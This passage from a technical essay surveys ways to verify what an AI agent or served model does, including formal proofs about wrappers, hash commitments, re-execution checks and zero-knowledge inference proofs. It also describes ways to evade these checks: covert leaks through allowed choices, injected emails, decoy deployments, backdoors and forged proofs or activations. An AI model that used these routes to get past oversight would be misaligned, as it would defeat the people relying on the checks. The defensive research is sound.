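2. B writes the program and computes its verification condition. This is a logical formula that a simple algorithm derives from the code, line by line, and its truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. For each loop, B has to add an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass.
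3. B proves the formula and sends A the program together with the proof.
4. A computes the formula again from the program it received and runs a small checker to confirm that the proof establishes that formula. If so, A can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

A has to trust its own policy, the algorithm that derives the formula, and the checker, but not B or any authority that vouches for B. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the formula usually changes and the proof fails. In the rare cases where the proof still passes, the altered program is also safe.

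Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than equivalents built with three established safety techniques, which add checks at run time or restrict the programming language.

In proof-carrying code, the kernel itself runs the program whose proof it checked, which rules out *Decoy*. But if B's program stays on B's computers, the proof covers only the file that B sent. A can therefore use proof-carrying code to verify that the file has the property, but can verify what is running only if A or a neutral host executes the program.

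### A proved wrapper around an unproved network

Nobody needs to understand the network inside B to prove something useful about B. Suppose A will send its attack data only if B's agent cannot pass them on, except to B's own security team and a national incident centre. B's firm offers this wrapper:

```
1  allowed = {"B-security", "incident-centre"}
2  while True:
3      request = network(context)
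4      if request.recipient in allowed:
5          send(a_data, request.recipient)
6      context.append(request)
```

The network reads its context and produces a request. The wrapper then either sends A's data to the recipient named in the request or does nothing. Let $P$ be the set of the two agreed recipients. The only rule in A's policy is that $r$ must belong to $P$ whenever the program executes `send(a_data, r)`.

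The loop invariant is that `allowed` equals $P$. Line 1 makes it true, and no later line changes `allowed`. What remains to prove for line 5 is

$$\forall r:\ (\text{allowed} = P \ \land\ r \in \text{allowed}) \rightarrow r \in P.$$

This is trivially true, and a proof takes a line or two. The network appears in the formula only as the unknown $r$, and the formula covers every value of $r$. The proof therefore holds whether the network is honest, badly trained or under the influence of a malicious message, and it would still hold if B's firm replaced the weights.

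The method also catches plausible mistakes, such as sending the data to `request.copy_to` in line 5. The formula would then become "for every pair $r$ and $c$, if $r$ is in $P$, then $c$ is in $P$". That is false, so B could not prove it and A would reject the program.

The argument assumes that calling the network returns a request and has no other effect. It would fail if the network could overwrite `allowed` or call `send` directly, so the wrapper must isolate the network from the wrapper's memory and tools.

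The proof also guarantees only what the wrapper won't do. It doesn't guarantee that the wrapper will send anything, because the network might never name an approved recipient. If A wants B's data in return, the wrapper needs another line that sends B's data as soon as A's data arrive, regardless of the network's output. In the data-sharing game, that line would matter most to A.

A fixed wrapper suits simple rules, but it becomes clumsy when an agent has many tools and has to change its plans. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose sealed environment demands a proof before every action, handle this by proving one action at a time. For each tool $T$, a model $D_T(i, s, s')$ lists the states $s'$ that a call with input $i$ might lead to from state $s$. If $C$ is the contract, the agent must prove

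$$\forall s':\ D_T(i, s, s') \rightarrow C(s')$$

for every state $s$ that fits what it can see and complies so far. It must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome, since otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, requires a recorded rating of at least 7 for any hotel, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove compliance and the environment rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. Asking again doesn't help, because the environment keeps the first answer. Later an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and that call fails too. The environment only has to check proofs,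 not recognise the commission or the scam.

### What a correct proof can miss

A proof about the wrapper does not rule out harm that the policy permits. B's security team is an approved recipient, and someone there could sell A's data. A network that has read A's data could also leak it slowly through choices that are all allowed, because each choice between the two recipients can signal one bit to anyone who watches the traffic. If the network also had a web-search tool, it could put the data directly into a query.

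Ciliberto and colleagues avoid some of this by having the environment send the passport at the agent's request, so the agent never reads its contents. They also point out that if the agent's network runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees, and no check on the agent's actions can stop this leak.

Other failures occur when a policy doesn't express what the parties meant. In another of their examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can prove compliance at every step and still deliver a useless trip. They suggest that AI systems could help by searching for outcomes that satisfy a draft contract but that the parties would hate, though they haven't tested how well this works. The danger is greater between rivals, since B may propose clauses that look neutral but favour B.

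The proof may also rest on a wrong description of the world. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, distinguish this from confidence that the deployed system fits those assumptions, for instance that the monitor sees every action. In my wrapper example, A has to know that `send` delivers to the named recipient and to nobody else. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues, which examined formally verified distributed systems and traced failures to the specifications and to the interfaces with unverified components.

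### The Lean-Verified Handshake

In the 2026 paper *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras puts a wrapper between agents whose internals nobody can read. Each agent declares "cooperate" or "defect" through the wrapper and is bound by that choice. Ondras proves in Lean that declaring "cooperate" is never worse than declaring "defect", and sometimes better, in any two-player game with the payoff order of a Stag Hunt. In such a game, each player likes mutual cooperation best but does badly by cooperating alone, so mistrust can keep both from cooperating. With the wrapper, mutual cooperation is also the only equilibrium where switching to another equilibrium can't help one player without hurting the other. The result extends to Stag Hunts with any number of players.

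The theorem doesn't cover the data-sharing game, which is not a Stag Hunt because each firm gains most by withholding while the other shares. A wrapper that releases both files or neither would still have a similar effect. Each firm would earn 2 if both agreed to use it and 1 otherwise, so a firm would never lose by agreeing.

The theorem assumes a trusted oracle, a component whose reports are truthful. Ondras states this assumption in Lean and gives one example of an oracle that satisfies it and one that doesn't, which shows that the condition is neither impossible to meet nor met by every oracle. But the paper only sketches the hardware attestation and digital credentials needed to apply the theorem to actual agents. The proof shows what a trustworthy wrapper would achieve, and A would still have to find out whether it is dealing with one.

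### How well AI systems write verified software

Formal verification was rare for decades because writing specifications and proofs by hand took so much labour. AI systems have quickly changed this. In 2025 the best model on VERINA, a benchmark of small verified programs in Lean, completed fewer than one proof in twenty on a single attempt. By 2026 language-model agents had written most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean library. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a substantial compiler correctness proof that Paraskevopoulou developed with a language model. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that an ordinary coding agent produced two independently checked software developments, and that a second agent reviewed each candidate that passed the checker.

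These successes show that AI can produce large verified programs, but not how often it would succeed on the kind of code firms already have. *VeriBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, tries to fill that gap by testing the whole process of turning Python source into verified Lean. *VeriBench* criticises many earlier benchmarks for testing only parts of this process. It also gives a good reason not to settle for ordinary tests. Popular coding benchmarks have repeatedly needed stronger test suites, and each new suite exposed bugs in programs that had passed the old one.

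It doesn't matter to A which system wrote a proof, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the proof of every theorem. People can then concentrate on what the theorems state. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes this division of labour, in which Claude wrote the proofs and staff compared the Lean statements with the English ones. The work exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, where the company had claimed a stronger form of secrecy for a protocol than it provided.

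A hostile prover could still attack the checking process. B might slip an extra axiom into its proof, or prove a slightly different statement under the same name. Lean can also run arbitrary code while it compiles a file, so just opening B's proof could be dangerous. *OEIS Open* (2026), which measures how many open mathematical conjectures language models can prove, shows how to guard against this. It takes only the source text from the model's environment and compiles it in a separate, clean one. A tool called SafeVerify then replays the result through the kernel, compares the statement with the original and rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A second checker confirmed all the accepted solutions except those to five conjectures whose specifications, written as Lean statements, had an unusual defect.

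### Checking a proof without seeing the program

B's firm may not want A to read its wrapper, and a proof about a program usually reveals much of its design. A zero-knowledge proof can convince A that a valid formal proof exists without showing it. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) presents the first such system for Lean. The prover writes out every inference that Lean's checker would make, and the zero-knowledge proof shows that each one follows the rules. In one example, the public statement specifies what a correct function for removing duplicates from a list must do, while the function's code stays secret.

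On an eight-core machine, zkPi, which covers only part of Lean, handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library, with a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem. In *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a complete Lean checker inside a virtual machine that produces zero-knowledge proofs of its own runs. Generating the zero-knowledge proof took 19 minutes even for $n + 0 = 0 + n$. Verifying it took about 0.3 seconds, while checking the original proof directly took 2.3 milliseconds. At present, then, A and B would have reason to use these methods only if they needed secrecy.

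Secrecy also adds software that A must trust. Wang and colleagues recount that Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it knew a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in the code behind the proof and used them to forge a proof that it knew an even more efficient algorithm.

The statement B proves must also be about B's own program, because "There is a program that shares whenever A shares" is true whatever B runs. In the use Laufer and colleagues have in mind, the customer holds the executable file and the theorem is about that file. If B keeps the whole program secret, the statement must refer to a commitment, a short string that fixes the program without revealing it.

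*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a secret system meets a specification, if the system moves between a limited number of states. The prover publishes the specification, a commitment to the system, and a certificate that bounds how often the system could still take a step towards violating the specification. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the certificate fits the committed system. Within two hours, the general method handled about $2^{12}$ states, and a method for programs in a restricted form handled about $2^{21}$. Every combination of values in memory counts as a state, so a program with only 21 bits of memory can have $2^{21}$ states. That limit could be enough for a small protocol that governs the exchange of data, but not for an entire agent. Because the certificate is public, a poorly chosen one may let A reconstruct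 the system, and how to choose one safely is an open problem.

The same idea also works for rules. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how someone can commit to a mechanism, such as the rules of an auction, and run it without disclosing it, while the participants verify its incentives and its outcome. *Ix*, a platform for zero-knowledge proof-carrying code in Lean, proposes using such proofs for updates, so that one version of a program would accept the next only with a proof that it is a correct successor. This would partly answer A's worry that B might change after the inspection.

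### Models that prove their answers

All these methods need a program that somebody can reason about. Another line of research leaves the network opaque and trains it to prove each of its answers. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced such self-proving models in 2024. The verifier is a fixed algorithm that is sound on every input, meaning that no model, however capable, can make it accept a wrong answer except with small probability. The requirement on the model is weaker, since it only has to give correct answers and prove them on most inputs from some distribution.

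Researchers trained a small network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the network could support it with the equation $84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6$. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can exceed 6. The verifier learns that the answer is right, but not how the network found it.

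Few questions have such a convenient check. Hammond and Adam-Day's work on neural interactive proofs, also from 2024, replaced the fixed algorithm with a second network that is trusted but weaker than the provers, and that learns to question them. They tested it on comparing graphs and finding faults in code. This extends the approach to questions for which nobody can write down a verifier, but it gives up the guarantee. A verifier that resists every prover it meets in training may still be fooled by a more capable one, which is the risk A faces with B.

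Even with a perfect verifier, each proof covers only one answer. B could prove a hundred statements about the attack data and then withhold the data, because none of those proofs covered that later choice.

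## Fixing which model is meant: hash commitments and re-execution

A proof about B's program is useful only if A knows which program the proof refers to. If the program is a short wrapper, A can keep a copy. But a network with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and B may not want to share it. B can instead give A a commitment, a short string that binds B to one file without revealing its contents.

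### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, outputs 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. For SHA-256, the best general method takes about $2^{128}$ attempts.

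If B sends A the hash of a message $m$, B cannot later claim to have meant a different message. Cryptographers call this property binding. A commitment should also be hiding, meaning that A learns nothing about $m$ from it, and a plain hash is not enough for that. If B hashes its decision, "share" or "withhold", A can hash both words and see which one matches. So B picks a long random string $r$ and sends

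$$C = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. To open the commitment, B sends $r$ and $m$, and A recomputes the hash. Until then, A would have to guess $r$, which is hopeless if $r$ has 256 random bits.

Weights need the random string too, even though A could never guess those of a private network. Without it, A could hash every openly published model and check whether B's supposedly proprietary network is one of them.

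Trust in a hash commitment depends on the hash function. Nobody has proved that any practical hash function has these properties, and people trust the common ones because many attempts to break them have failed.

### Opening one block of a large file

A may want to check part of the weights without receiving the rest. For this, B can use a Merkle tree. Suppose B divides its weights into four blocks, $w_1$ to $w_4$, and computes

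$$h_i = H(w_i), \quad h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}).$$

B publishes only the root. If A asks for the third block, B sends $w_3$ and two hashes, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. A computes $h_3$ from the block, $h_{34}$ from $h_3$ and $h_4$, and the root from $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$. If the result equals the published root, $w_3$ is the block that B committed to.

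Doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to the opening. With about a million blocks, B would send 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, along with the block. To keep the other blocks hidden, B adds a fresh random string to each one before hashing it.

### Commit, then reveal

When two firms exchange programs, the one that reveals second has an advantage. If B's firm reads that A's program would accept less than an even split, it can write a program that demands exactly that. The firms can avoid this by committing first:

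1. A's firm sends $H(\text{"A"} \| r_A \| p_A)$, where $p_A$ is its program and $r_A$ a random string. B's firm sends $H(\text{"B"} \| r_B \| p_B)$.
2. Once each firm has the other's commitment, both reveal their programs and random strings.
3. Each firm recomputes the other's hash and rejects the program if it doesn't match.

The names prevent copying. Without them, B's firm could send A's commitment back as its own, wait for A to reveal, and then reveal the same thing. In a sealed-bid auction, this would let B match A's bid before seeing it.

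However, the procedure doesn't solve the original problem of sharing data. If both firms commit to their attack data and A opens first, B can read A's file and refuse to open its own. B then gets 3 and A gets 0, as before. Each firm could put down a deposit that it loses if it refuses, but then they need someone to hold the deposits.

### What a matching hash shows

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since B committed to it. It doesn't show that the file is good, since B can commit to a network with a backdoor as easily as to any other. It also doesn't show that B is running the file, since B can commit to *Honest*, open the commitment whenever A asks, and run *Decoy* the whole time.

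*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists a hash of the weights as one way to identify a model. It contrasts the hash with a model card, in which developers describe a model's training data, intended use and test results. A model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. B's behaviour also depends on its prompt and wrapper, so A would want commitments to those as well.

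Hashes also can't show how similar two models are. If B's engineers save the same weights in another file format, the hash changes as completely as if they had replaced the network.

The commitment is still useful because it connects separate pieces of evidence. If an auditor examines a network on Monday and publishes its root, evidence about what B ran on Friday can refer to the same root. According to *Sable* (2026), that evidence has to establish that $y = F(W, x, r)$, meaning that the committed weights $W$ produce the output $y$ from the prompt $x$ and a random seed $r$ that the server didn't choose. The evidence can come from trusted hardware, a cryptographic proof, statistical fingerprints, or other parties who repeat the computation.

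### Repeating a sample of the work

The most direct check is for someone else who has the weights to run the same input and compare the results. Doing this for every answer would double the total work, so the verifier checks a random sample. If B cheats on a fraction $f$ of its answers and A checks $n$ of them at random, the probability of catching B at least once is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

| Fraction cheated | 20 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks |
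|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| **1%** | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| **0.1%** | 2% | 10% | 39% |

The formula assumes that checking a cheated answer always exposes it, and that B cannot predict which answers A will check. B should therefore commit to a log of all its inputs and answers before A draws the sample. Otherwise B could wait to learn which answers A will check and run the genuine model only for those.

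Sampling works well against a provider that cheats routinely to save money. It works badly if B cheats only on the one request in 1,000 that matters, since 100 random checks would catch that only about 10% of the time. A should always check the decisive run before sending any data. Even then, repeating the run confirms only the network's output, which B's wrapper could still discard.

A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. In the data-sharing game, B gains 1 by withholding when A shares. If a check catches this one time in ten, a fine above 10 makes withholding unprofitable on average, provided somebody can collect the fine.

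All of this requires the verifier to have the weights. If B won't give them to A, the firms could use a neutral auditor. B would have to trust the auditor to keep the weights secret, and A would have to trust it to do the checks honestly.

### Why honest runs differ

Comparing two runs is hard because the same network doesn't always give the same result. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

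The chips that run neural networks split long sums into many parts. The order in which they combine the parts depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests are running, and a different order can slightly change the result because of rounding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if a rounding error changes one token, all the later ones can change too.

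*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times. The software always chose the model's top-scoring token, yet the runs produced 80 different outputs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with the same setting, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

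Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of every sum, but then the prover and verifier need the same hardware and software, and the computation may run more slowly. If the order isn't fixed, comparing hashes of the results is useless, because two correctly computed results that differ only in the last digit have unrelated hashes. The verifier then has to decide how much difference between results to accept.

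### Checks with a tolerance

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares activations, the numbers a network computes internally while producing an answer. For every 32 tokens, the prover records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the text again, and compares the two sets of numbers. It rejects the run if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in rough size, or if their finer digits differ too much on average.

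In the team's tests, honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 such mismatches. Runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and runs of a different model produced at least 125. The method gave no false positives or false negatives. It took the prover 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

These results show very good detection of a cheaper model or an added prompt. But Ong and colleagues say slight retraining is much harder to detect, and a hostile B might need only that to plant a backdoor.

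Karvonen and colleagues also point out that matching activations show that the genuine model has processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. B could write "I will withhold" by hand, run the genuine model over those words and record activations that match perfectly.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking how the text was chosen. At each step, the network gives every possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total

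$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

If A and B agree on the random seed, A can generate the same noise and work out which token $\hat t$ B should have chosen. When B reports a token $t^*$, A computes the gap $z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$. The gap is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding changed the outcome of a near tie, and usually large if the token was produced some other way. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

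Token-DiFR requires no extra work from the prover, and the verifier needs one pass over the text. After 300 tokens, it almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs with weights compressed from 16 bits each to 4. Subtler compression of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the standard score missed a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when runs on several types of chip counted as honest. A variant that gives more weight to rare large gaps could detect the change.

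B must not choose the seed, because it could run the genuine model with many seeds until one gave the answer it wanted. The tolerance also lets B report either "share" or "withhold" and blame rounding when the two nearly tie, so A should require a clear margin at the decisive word.

Both methods require the verifier to run the model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li et al., 2024) avoids this with the help of a trusted platform. The platform trains a small network that performs a task well only when given the specified model's internal states. The provider returns a compressed version of its model's internal states, and the user checks whether the task can be done with them.

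In the first version of the test, an attacker could forge the states 99.9% of the time without running any language model. The platform therefore gives each user a secret that changes the correct answer. With these secrets, the test wrongly flagged an honest provider on fewer than 5% of queries and accepted a smaller model on fewer than 3%. If errors on different queries are independent, both rates fall below 1 in 100,000 after 30 queries. A provider can pose as a user and collect secrets, so the platform has to replace each one after a few hundred queries and eventually retrain the whole system.

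### Checking less than a whole run

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the verifier's work by checking only parts of a run. B puts all the activations from the run into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A picks a random output $j$ and asks B to open its activation $a_j$ and the activations $a_i$ that feed into it. With the true weights $w_{ij}$, A checks that

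$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function that belongs to the network's design. A then picks one of those inputs at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the original prompt, which B cannot alter.

The team first tried checking neurons scattered at random, but this often missed a substitution because two models' activations tend to differ only in the later layers. Following a whole path through the network worked much better. This takes the prover milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes.

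In exchange, A gets weaker soundness. The formal argument covers a provider that uses a substantially different model. The researchers also tried several ways of forging the activations. All of them failed, but a more capable opponent might find one that works. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a committed record can contain invalid computation outside the part the verifier checks. The openings also reveal some of the network's internals to A.

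Another approach is to accept results by default and examine them only if someone objects. Suppose B runs a computation with a million steps, and A repeats it and gets a different result. A and B compare their values at the halfway point. If the values match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. They then repeat the comparison on that half. After about 20 rounds they have isolated one step, and a referee needs to compute only that step to see who is wrong.

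In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) adapt this to rounding errors by giving each operation in the network its own tolerance. Their system slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3%. They attacked it by adding small errors that stayed within the tolerances but might add up to a different answer. With tolerances based on measured differences between chips, the attacks never succeeded. With looser limits derived from the rules of computer arithmetic, they succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on one model.

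The scheme needs someone willing to repeat the computation during a fixed period, and some disputes go to a committee with an honest majority. A has a strong incentive to do the checking itself, but if it has already sent its data before it wins a dispute, it can get only compensation.

### Judging a model by its answers

Often the verifier can only send questions and read the replies. For this case, *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistical test of whether answers from the service and answers from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same source. The test checks only whether the answers are typical of the model, so it leaves a cheat much more freedom than a check with a shared seed does.

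Cai and colleagues tried several tests of this kind against providers who cheat. A trained text classifier was right about 50% of the time when telling a model from its compressed version, the same as guessing. Asking the model its name failed when the provider instructed it to give another one. When a compressed version wrote a fifth of the answers, the equality test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

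Tests worked better when they used the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which some services report. These probabilities are very sensitive to changes in the weights, but a provider can stop reporting them, and the verifier still needs its own copy of the model.

*API-TAIL* gets more information out of text alone. The auditor runs each answer through its own copy of the claimed model and measures how unlikely the answer is under that model. An honest host's unusual settings tend to shift this measure in the same direction for all the answers, so *API-TAIL* first corrects for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still stand out. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. One host openly adds its own prompt, and the test flagged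 it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, even though nothing suggested that it had replaced the model.

Such tests can still expose careless fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that 11 of 24 services failed a fingerprint test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers tested. The paper cautions that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, of which model is running, and that passing once doesn't show which model will handle later requests.

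## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced an output

Nearly all the checks of a running model described so far need someone who has a copy of its weights, and most give only statistical evidence. A cryptographic proof avoids both limits. B commits to its weights once, then sends its answer with a proof that those weights produced it. A can check the proof without seeing the weights, but B has to do far more computation to generate the proof than to produce the answer.

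### The claim

Let $C$ be B's published commitment and $F$ the network's architecture, which means everything about the network except its weights. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, B claims:

> There exist weights $W$ that open $C$ and for which $F(W, x) = y$.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) gives this as the statement that current proof systems for language models check. A knows $F$, $x$, $y$ and $C$, and only $W$ is secret. The literal meaning of "there exist" is too weak, because other files could in principle also open $C$. Stronger proof systems therefore guarantee that the prover knows such weights, and the binding property of the commitment keeps B from switching to a second set.

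Besides soundness, the proof needs completeness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that the verifier accepts if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers define this using a simulator, an algorithm that takes only public information and produces transcripts nobody can tell from real ones. If A could have produced such a transcript without B's help, the transcript can't contain B's secrets. This is compatible with soundness because the simulator has a privilege that a real prover lacks, such as choosing the verifier's random questions in advance.

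### From a network to equations

Runs of the same network can differ slightly because of rounding, but a proof requires a function with exactly one correct output for each input. B's engineers therefore first convert the network to whole numbers by multiplying each weight by a fixed scale and rounding the result. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95.

The conversion produces a slightly different model, which B has to use for its answers. In *Sable*, which converts the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's top choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Conversions of two related models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. These differences are fine for most customers, but if A relies on an auditor's tests, the auditor should have tested the converted version, because about one token in seven could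 differ from the original's, possibly including the word "share".

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid the conversion by proving that each operation in ordinary serving software rounded its result within set bounds. In calibration runs on five models, about 3.8 million such checks produced no false rejections. A would then have to work out how much room the bounds leave for cheating, as with the tolerances in *TAO*.

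The proof systems calculate modulo a prime number $p$, so numbers wrap around to 0 after $p - 1$, as on a clock. With $p = 7$, 3 × 5 equals 1. An equation can therefore hold modulo $p$ but be false in ordinary arithmetic, which B could exploit. Sable's prime is about $2^{31}$, and a single sum in a large network can reach $2^{29}$ or $2^{30}$, so its design includes proven limits on every operation to ensure that no equation it checks can wrap around.

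B then writes down every intermediate number of the run and the equations that link them. The equations can check a result without repeating the computation that produced it. For example, in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Yunxiao Wang (2025) handles a step that needs a square root by letting the prover supply the answer $s$ and checking that $s^2 \le n < (s+1)^2$. For $n = 50$, only $s = 7$ passes.

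For a run of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, the list has about 600 billion numbers. A could check them one by one, but that would take longer than running the network and would reveal the weights.

### Freivalds' test

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without recomputing it. Suppose $X$ holds a layer's inputs and $W$ its weights, and B claims that their product is $Y$:

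$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad Y = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

A picks a random vector, say $r = (1, 2)$, and computes $Wr = (17, 23)$ and then $X(Wr) = (63, 143)$. B's product $Y$ gives the same result, $Yr = (63, 143)$, so it passes. If B had changed the last entry of $Y$ from 50 to 51, $Yr$ would be $(63, 145)$ and A would notice.

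Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a realistic size, takes about 69 billion multiplications in the usual way, while the test takes about 50 million.

A wrong product passes if its errors cancel. If B had known in advance that $r$ would be $(1, 2)$, it could have replaced the bottom row with $(45, 49)$, since 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143. A must therefore choose $r$ after B has fixed $Y$. If A draws each entry of $r$ at random from $p$ values, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$. This is because, for any wrong entry of $Y$, at most one value of the entry of $r$ that multiplies it makes the errors in that row cancel, whatever the other entries of $r$ are.

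This test alone hides nothing, because A needs $X$, $W$ and $Y$ to run it. But modern proof systems use the same idea of checking a large computation at a random point that the prover could not predict.

### Sumcheck

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum. For example, the top left entry above is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The sumcheck protocol lets A check a sum without adding up its terms.

The first step is to write the row and the column as formulas in a position $k$. The row is $a(k) = 1 + k$, which gives 1 and 2 for $k = 0$ and $k = 1$. The column is $b(k) = 5 + 2k$, which gives 5 and 7. B claims that $g(0) + g(1) = 19$, where $g(k) = a(k)\,b(k)$.

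1. B multiplies out the formula and sends $g(k) = 5 + 7k + 2k^2$.
2. A checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19$.
3. A picks a random number for $k$, say 10, and works out that $g(10) = 5 + 70 + 200 = 275$.
4. A checks this against the original formulas: $a(10) \times b(10) = 11 \times 25 = 275$.

If B falsely claims that the sum is 20, it has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20, such as $5 + 8k + 2k^2$. At $k = 10$ this gives 285 instead of the correct 275. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two points, so if $k$ is chosen at random from $p$ numbers, the false claim goes undetected with probability at most $2/p$.

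For a sum of 4,096 terms, each term's position is a string of 12 bits. The protocol takes 12 rounds, and each round replaces one bit with a random number and halves the number of terms left to sum. To check all the entries of a matrix at once, A first asks about a random combination of them, which serves the same purpose as $r$ in Freivalds' test.

A still needs $a(10)$ and $b(10)$ for the last step. The value $b(10) = 25$ is a weighted combination of the two weights, −9 × 5 + 10 × 7. B proves this value against its commitment. A plain Merkle tree can only open blocks of the file, so these systems use commitments that also support proofs about weighted combinations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that some add an error-correcting code to the Merkle tree, while others rely on elliptic curves.

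The value $a(10)$ depends on the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so B must next prove that this value is correct. The proof thus runs backwards through the network, from the answer to the prompt.

### Lookup tables

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions, such as exponentials, that are not sums and products. Expressing them as equations modulo a prime would take a great many of them. The designers instead publish a table of all the permitted input and output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

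*NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) approximates nonlinear functions with tables of 65,536 entries. For GELU, a common nonlinear function, the table's values were off by 0.026% on average. Using the tables instead of the exact functions had no measurable effect on how well the three tested models predicted text.

B can prove that its pairs are in the table without listing them. One method, which Haböck published in 2022 and Sable uses, first turns every pair into a single number. Let $a_i$ be the numbers for the pairs B used, $t_j$ those for the table, and $m_j$ how often B used the table's entry $j$. A picks a random $z$, and B proves that

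$$\sum_i \frac{1}{z - a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{z - t_j}.$$

If B used a pair that isn't in the table, the left side has a term with no counterpart on the right, and the two sides almost certainly differ. Both sides are long sums, so variants of sumcheck can check them.

If B uses the same false pair exactly $p$ times, its terms add up to $p/(z - a)$, which is 0 modulo $p$, so the equation doesn't detect the cheating. Small networks never need that many lookups, but the run of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion. Sable's $p$ is about 2 billion, so the system has to split the lookups into batches smaller than $p$.

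### Removing the conversation

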